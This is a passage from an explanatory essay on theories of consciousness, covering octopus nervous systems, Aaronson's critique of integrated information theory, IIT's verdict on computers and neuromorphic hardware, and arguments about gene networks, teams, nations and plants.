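| Two optic lobes, which process vision | 120–180 million |
| Eight arms | 350 million |

Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the three parts, or one for every 17,000 neurons. In the human cortex, roughly 200 million fibres connect the two hemispheres, which have about 16 billion neurons between them, or one fibre for every 80 neurons.

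An octopus's brain seems to choose an action while the arms control the details. When researchers stimulated the brain's highest movement centres, several arms made the same movement at once, and the researchers couldn't get one arm to move alone. A severed arm still pulls away from a pinprick, and its suckers can grasp things for up to three hours after it is cut off.

Carls-Diamante raises the possibility that each arm has its own experience, alongside whatever the brain experiences. The severed arms are poor evidence for this. Birch notes that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus even when disconnected from the brain, and few people conclude from this that the cord feels anything. The arm's wiring is a better reason to consider the idea, since each arm combines touch, taste and position and may store information for minutes.

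Recent anatomical work gives mixed evidence about how integrated a cephalopod arm is. *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2024) found that the nerve cord running down each arm is divided into repeating segments, which suggests a modular design. But *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* (Olson and Ragsdale, 2026) used dyes to trace several bundles of fibres that run lengthwise through the cord and could coordinate distant segments. An arm may therefore be more integrated than its segments suggest, though dyes show only where fibres go, not how strongly the neurons affect one another.

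Under IIT, the narrow link between arms and brain makes the octopus easy to divide into separate subjects. If the brain and the arms each have a higher φₛ than the whole animal, it could contain as many as nine subjects, with no experience belonging to the whole. GNWT instead suggests that the arms are unconscious specialists and that any workspace is in the brain. *Cephalopod Behavior* identifies brain lobes that may work like a thalamus and cortex, integrating signals from the whole body. Some information certainly comes together in the brain, because an octopus that learns a visual task with one eye can later perform it with the other, though less well.

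Nobody has calculated φₛ for an octopus or any of its parts, so even someone who accepts IIT can't yet say how many conscious subjects an octopus contains. If octopuses aren't conscious at all, their divided wiring only explains how they control eight flexible arms.

### Has anyone measured integration across species?

Most comparisons so far have been among mammals. Researchers have used PCI in rodents as well as humans, and have compared synergy in humans and macaques. In 2021, Angus Leung and colleagues applied a measure based on IIT to recordings from fruit flies, and found that it fell under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Maldarelli and Güntürkün say that nobody has yet tested PCI in birds, and there seems to be nothing comparable for octopuses.

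These results can show whether integration falls when an animal of a given species becomes unresponsive. They can't rank species such as crows and rats against each other, because the scores also depend on how many electrodes researchers use, where they place them and how they stimulate the brain.

### Number, density or connections?

Having more neurons is associated with cleverer behaviour, at least in birds. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which species with more neurons in the pallium were more likely to invent new behaviours. But the human cerebellum, which has over a hundred times as many neurons as an octopus, shows that having many neurons isn't enough for consciousness.

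Neuron density is an even worse guide to consciousness. The cerebellum holds most of the human brain's neurons in roughly a tenth of the brain's mass, so its neurons are packed far more densely than those in the cortex. Close packing might still help indirectly by shortening the distance that signals travel between neighbouring neurons.

Of these brains' features, their connection patterns best fit the proposed signs of consciousness. In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, Koch observes that a bee's mushroom bodies, unlike the cerebellum, have many recurrent connections, and he expects the bee's brain to form a single conscious whole under IIT. In pigeons, a few densely connected hubs, including the NCL, link the specialised areas of the forebrain, the layout GNWT requires. The avian visual system also has the feedback connections that recurrent processing theory requires. IIT's supporters would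 look for a grid like the one they describe in the mammalian cortex, but nobody has found one in birds yet.

However, this fit is partly circular, because loops and hubs count as signs of consciousness largely on the basis of theories developed from mammals. The independent support comes from a single comparison within humans, whose cortex has these features and whose cerebellum mostly lacks them.

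Wiring also can't be the whole explanation, since it barely changes when an animal falls asleep. Godfrey-Smith suggests that evolution has been free to vary the layout of brains, with or without a cortex, while certain large-scale patterns of activity remained much the same. Birds offer a good test because, like mammals, they have REM and non-REM sleep. If a crow's response to stimulation became simpler in non-REM sleep and under anaesthesia, as a mammal's does, it would show that a brain without a six-layered cortex can support the kind of activity that goes with consciousness in people.

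## Can networks without neurons match or exceed brains?

Crows, bees and octopuses have very different brains from ours, but they all have neurons. If only wiring matters for consciousness, a network made of another material might be as conscious as a brain, or more so. IIT has the boldest implications here, because it applies the same formula to neurons, logic gates and groups of people.

### Aaronson's objection

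In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that a high Φ can't be enough for consciousness, because some very simple machines could have a far higher Φ than any brain.

His main example is a calculation that treats a list of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at n points, and keeps only the remainder after dividing each value by a prime number, p. If the list is 3, 1, 2 and p is 7, the polynomial is 3 + x + 2x². Its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 13 and 24, which leave remainders of 6, 6 and 3. Changing the last number in the list from 2 to 3 changes all three remainders, to 0, 3 and 5. CDs and DVDs use codes based on this kind of calculation, because spreading each piece of data over many values lets the player recover data destroyed by a scratch.

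Now divide the machine into two parts, A and B, and let m be the number of values in the smaller part. If p is large enough, each part passes the other as much information as the smaller part can hold:

EI(A→B) + EI(B→A) = 2m × log₂(p)

Once we correct for the size of the smaller part, as the early versions of IIT require, every split is equally weak. The theory had no rule for choosing between tied splits, so Φ could be anything from 2 log₂(p) to n log₂(p). Aaronson got a definite answer by making the machine calculate only half the outputs and produce each one twice. Φ is then (n/2) × log₂(p), or half the information the machine can hold. He found it suspicious that he had to make the machine mix information *less* to guarantee a high Φ.

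Φ grows with n without limit. Aaronson thinks a machine with an n of about 10¹⁴ would have a higher Φ than any plausible estimate for a human brain, even though it only evaluates a polynomial.

One objection is that a real logic gate is connected to only a few others. Aaronson replies that engineers could arrange the gates in an expander graph, where each gate might have only three connections but any group of gates connects to a larger group at the next stage. Another objection is that signals in his machine travel only one way, which makes Φ zero in later versions of IIT. He would fix this by feeding the outputs back in as new inputs.

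Someone would have to build such a machine out of real gates, because IIT assigns Φ to physical parts, and a program that performed the calculation on an ordinary computer wouldn't count. Aaronson therefore understates the difficulty when he says that the machine wouldn't be hard to set up with existing computers. But nothing prevents building it in principle, so his objection still applies.

### Tononi's conscious grid

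Tononi accepted the conclusion. In a reply that Aaronson quotes in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he says that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. (An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) Aaronson calculates that a grid of n gates has a Φ of only about √n, so doubling Φ takes four times as many gates, but Φ can still grow without limit. A single line of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is.

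Tononi argues that science often overturns common sense, as it did the belief that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson answers that we need some clear cases to know what "conscious" means. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would replace the thermometer. His argument is a good reason to distrust a theory that calls people unconscious, but a weaker reason to distrust one that calls a grid conscious, because we can check in many ways that boiling water is hot but cannot check that a grid feels nothing.

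Tononi also asks Aaronson to look at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it contains a vast number of locations, each left or right of others and near or far from them. Tononi thinks that only a physical system with matching relations among its parts, such as a grid, could produce this experience. Aaronson replies that the points on a rope also have an order, yet IIT denies that a line of gates is conscious. A defender of IIT can say that integration determines whether there is an experience, while the relations determine what it is like. In that case, the blank wall example suggests why a grid in a conscious brain might make space feel extended, but it doesn't show that a grid on its own feels anything.

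Tononi counts it as a success that IIT gives the cerebellum a small role in consciousness. Aaronson's best reply is to ask how Tononi knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious. If Tononi answers that it seems obvious, Aaronson can say that it also seems obvious that the grid isn't conscious.

The patients who lost most of their cerebellum give Tononi evidence beyond intuition, at least about the person's own consciousness, but nobody has comparable evidence about a grid. All such evidence comes from human brains, which share many features besides integration. It fits equally well with integration being sufficient for consciousness and with integration being one of several requirements. Aaronson allows that a high Φ may be necessary. Only the view that integration is sufficient implies that grids are conscious, and the evidence from brains gives no reason to prefer that view.

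If Tononi is right, brains are special only in a limited way. A brain may integrate a great deal of information for its size and energy use while keeping an animal alive. But measured by Φ alone, a large enough grid would be more conscious than a brain, despite having no intelligence, memories or needs.

### Why IIT gives computers so little consciousness

According to the same theory, an ordinary computer could not have much experience, even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. Tononi and Koch expect such a computer to break up into many tiny complexes, because each component in a digital circuit receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few.

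Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this on an example small enough for exact calculation. They designed a network of four logic gates and a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the computer works:

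1. Four of its units, the data registers, store the current state of the simulated network.
2. Other registers store the program, which lists the next state for every possible current state.
3. A selector circuit uses the current state to look up the next one.
4. Buffers hold the answer until a clock signal lets the data registers change.

The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the network, but it goes through the same sequence of states for as long as it runs.

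| | Four-gate network | 117-gate computer |
|---|---|---|
| System integrated information (φₛ) of the whole | Above zero | Zero |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex | About 391 | No more than 6 |

A Φ of 391 doesn't mean the network has a rich experience, because the number of possible relations grows so fast that even a network of ten units could have an enormously higher Φ.

The researchers then gave the computer a different four-gate network to simulate. The new network's cause-and-effect structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's own structure hardly changed. So the computer's tiny complexes reflect how it is built, not what it simulates. Treating groups of gates as larger units didn't help, partly because signals still had to pass through a few bottlenecks. Marshall and colleagues say the computer could be extended to simulate any system and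 would still have these bottlenecks.

This shows that IIT has the consequence its supporters describe. But a functionalist can accept every calculation and still reject the theory, so the result isn't independent evidence that computers are unconscious. Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) challenges IIT's conclusion with variations on the gradual replacement of neurons. Still, IIT meets Kanai and Ma's demand that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious should identify the structure it lacks.

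Under IIT, whether a computer is conscious depends on how it is built, not on whether it is made of silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Engineers already make neuromorphic hardware, which imitates some features of nervous systems. One such machine, SpiNNaker, simulates its neurons on ordinary processors, so under IIT it should be judged much like any other computer. BrainScaleS is a better candidate for consciousness because physical circuits play the role of individual neurons.

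Nobody has yet calculated the result for such a machine. Marshall and colleagues propose to start with small models, and they consider three possible outcomes. The hardware might have almost no integrated structure, a rich structure that matches the system it simulates, or a rich structure unrelated to the simulation. In the last case, the machine would be conscious, but its reports would be no guide to what it felt. It could talk about the taste of coffee while having a quite different experience.

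### Gene networks and human teams

Cells also contain networks of genes. A gene can produce a protein that switches other genes on or off, and those genes may in turn affect the first. In 2025 Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin tested whether computer models of such networks become more integrated when they learn.

Researchers trained 29 models based on real biological networks, using a version of Pavlov's experiment, in which a dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell. At first, raising the level of one molecule in a model triggered a response, while raising the level of a second did not. After the two had risen together, the second could trigger the response alone. The connections between the genes stayed the same, so the network stored its memory in the levels of its molecules. Training more than doubled a measure of integration on average.

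That measure, causal emergence, is how much better the state of the whole network predicts its future than the states of its separate parts do. It is close to the idea behind Φ, but it uses statistical prediction and does not search for the weakest split in a cause-and-effect structure. The result suggests that learning can raise integration without any neurons. Living neurons in a dish and simulated agents have shown similar changes, so a rise in integration with learning is not specific to brains. It is also not good evidence of experience in cells, particularly because the researchers studied models and not the cells themselves.

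In 2018 David Engel and Thomas Malone applied a proxy for Φ to groups of people. The proxy measures how much information a group's activity at one moment carries about its activity at another, beyond what the group's separate parts carry about themselves. Four-person teams with higher scores did better on a wide range of tasks, and groups of Wikipedia editors with higher scores produced better articles. The score for communication over the internet also rose over six years.

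Engel and Malone present the measure as a way to study collaboration, which seems the right reading. A team might score highly because its members listen and respond to one another. To find out whether the team is conscious according to IIT, researchers would also have to compare its integration with that of each member's brain. The scores can't be used for that comparison because they treat each person as a single unit.

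### Could the United States be conscious?

Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that the United States is probably conscious if materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical, is true. His argument starts with two imaginary aliens that behave as intelligently as we do. One is like a squid whose thinking is spread among detachable limbs, which exchange signals very quickly even when they are far apart. The other looks like a woolly mammoth but has ten million insects in its head instead of neurons.

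1. A materialist should accept that these aliens could be conscious, because it would be arbitrary to require a body like ours.
2. So a conscious being can have widely separated parts, and its parts can be whole animals.
3. The United States has many of the features that materialists usually associate with consciousness. Its parts exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors itself, pursues goals and responds to threats.
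4. So a materialist has no good reason to deny that it is conscious.

The third step seems the weakest. The aliens can hold a conversation and act as one, while a country usually acts through officials who already understand what they are doing. We may be able to explain everything the country does by what its people think and feel, without supposing that the country itself has experiences. But we could also explain everything you do by what your neurons do, and that doesn't show that you are unconscious, so the materialist needs a principle that separates the two cases.

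Under IIT's exclusion rule, a set of parts is conscious only if it is more integrated than every set that overlaps with it. Speech carries only about 40 bits per second, and people's brains are far more tightly connected internally than they are to one another. If each person's brain is more integrated than the country (has a higher φₛ), then the people are conscious and the country isn't. Tononi and Koch conclude that groups of individuals have no experience of their own.

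However, Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* points out that the rule has a strange consequence. If the members of a group communicated so intensely that the group became more integrated than any of them, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious. This could happen to an obsessed couple or a whole nation. Schwitzgebel objects that people could then lose consciousness while behaving exactly as before. The change that triggered this might also be tiny, such as one more message between two strangers.

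A defender can say that this would require links between people far stronger than speech. That makes the consequence irrelevant to ordinary life, but it doesn't make the rule more plausible. Without the rule, though, IIT would imply that a person contains a huge number of overlapping conscious subjects, since many parts of a brain have some integration of their own. Materialists who reject IIT need another justification for the rule if they want to use it. A supporter of GNWT could argue instead that a country has nothing like ignition, although news that reaches everyone at once is a little like broadcasting.

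### Plants

Plants have no neurons, but they send electrical signals and respond flexibly to their surroundings. A Venus flytrap usually closes only if an insect touches its trigger hairs twice within about half a minute, so it must keep some trace of the first touch. General anaesthetics stop the trap from closing. Some researchers think such abilities could be signs of a simple form of experience.

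In 2019 Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued that plants neither have nor need consciousness. They pointed out that plants have nothing like the complex brains of animals usually considered conscious, and that electrical signals in plants have other uses. A chemical signal that builds up with each touch and then fades could explain how the flytrap counts. Anaesthetics affect the membranes of many kinds of cell, so their effect on a plant doesn't show that the plant was aware.

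The case for plant consciousness is weak at present. Even Seth doesn't think being alive is enough for consciousness. Under IIT, whether a plant is conscious would depend on whether its cells form a complex larger than a single cell, and nobody has calculated this.

### Which theories favour neurons?

*Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the properties that IIT requires as neither computational nor distinctively biological. Most other theories also require something neurons do or a structure they form, but only some restrict which materials can do or form it.

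| Theory | What consciousness requires | What else might have it |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | A physically integrated cause-and-effect structure | Grids of gates and some brain-like hardware, but not a simulation on an ordinary computer |
| GNWT | Ignition, and broadcasting to many specialised systems | Any machine that does this, perhaps including one running software |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback from later to earlier stages of processing | Many networks with loops, unless only certain loops count |
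| Higher-order theories | Representing one's own mental states | A machine that represents its own states in the right way |
| McFadden's field theory | A complex electromagnetic field that affects behaviour | Hardware designed to produce and use such a field |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Being alive, and probably more | Other living things, and perhaps artificial life |

Even Block's meat hypothesis and Godfrey-Smith's view, which come closest to favouring neurons themselves, leave room for suitable artificial devices.

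The choice of theory therefore strongly affects the verdict about any particular machine. Chandaria and colleagues show this for today's language models by combining different assumptions about which kind of organisation matters with different interpretations of the evidence. They get probabilities of consciousness ranging from below 0.01 to about 0.8, which they offer as an illustration of how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate.

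IIT is unusual in clearly implying that a machine could be more conscious than a brain, because Φ has no upper limit. In GNWT, ignition either happens or doesn't, so a machine with a working global workspace might match a person, but a larger workspace might not make it more conscious in any sense. The machine might be conscious of more things at once, or of things that we can't perceive, but that would be a difference in the contents of its experience.
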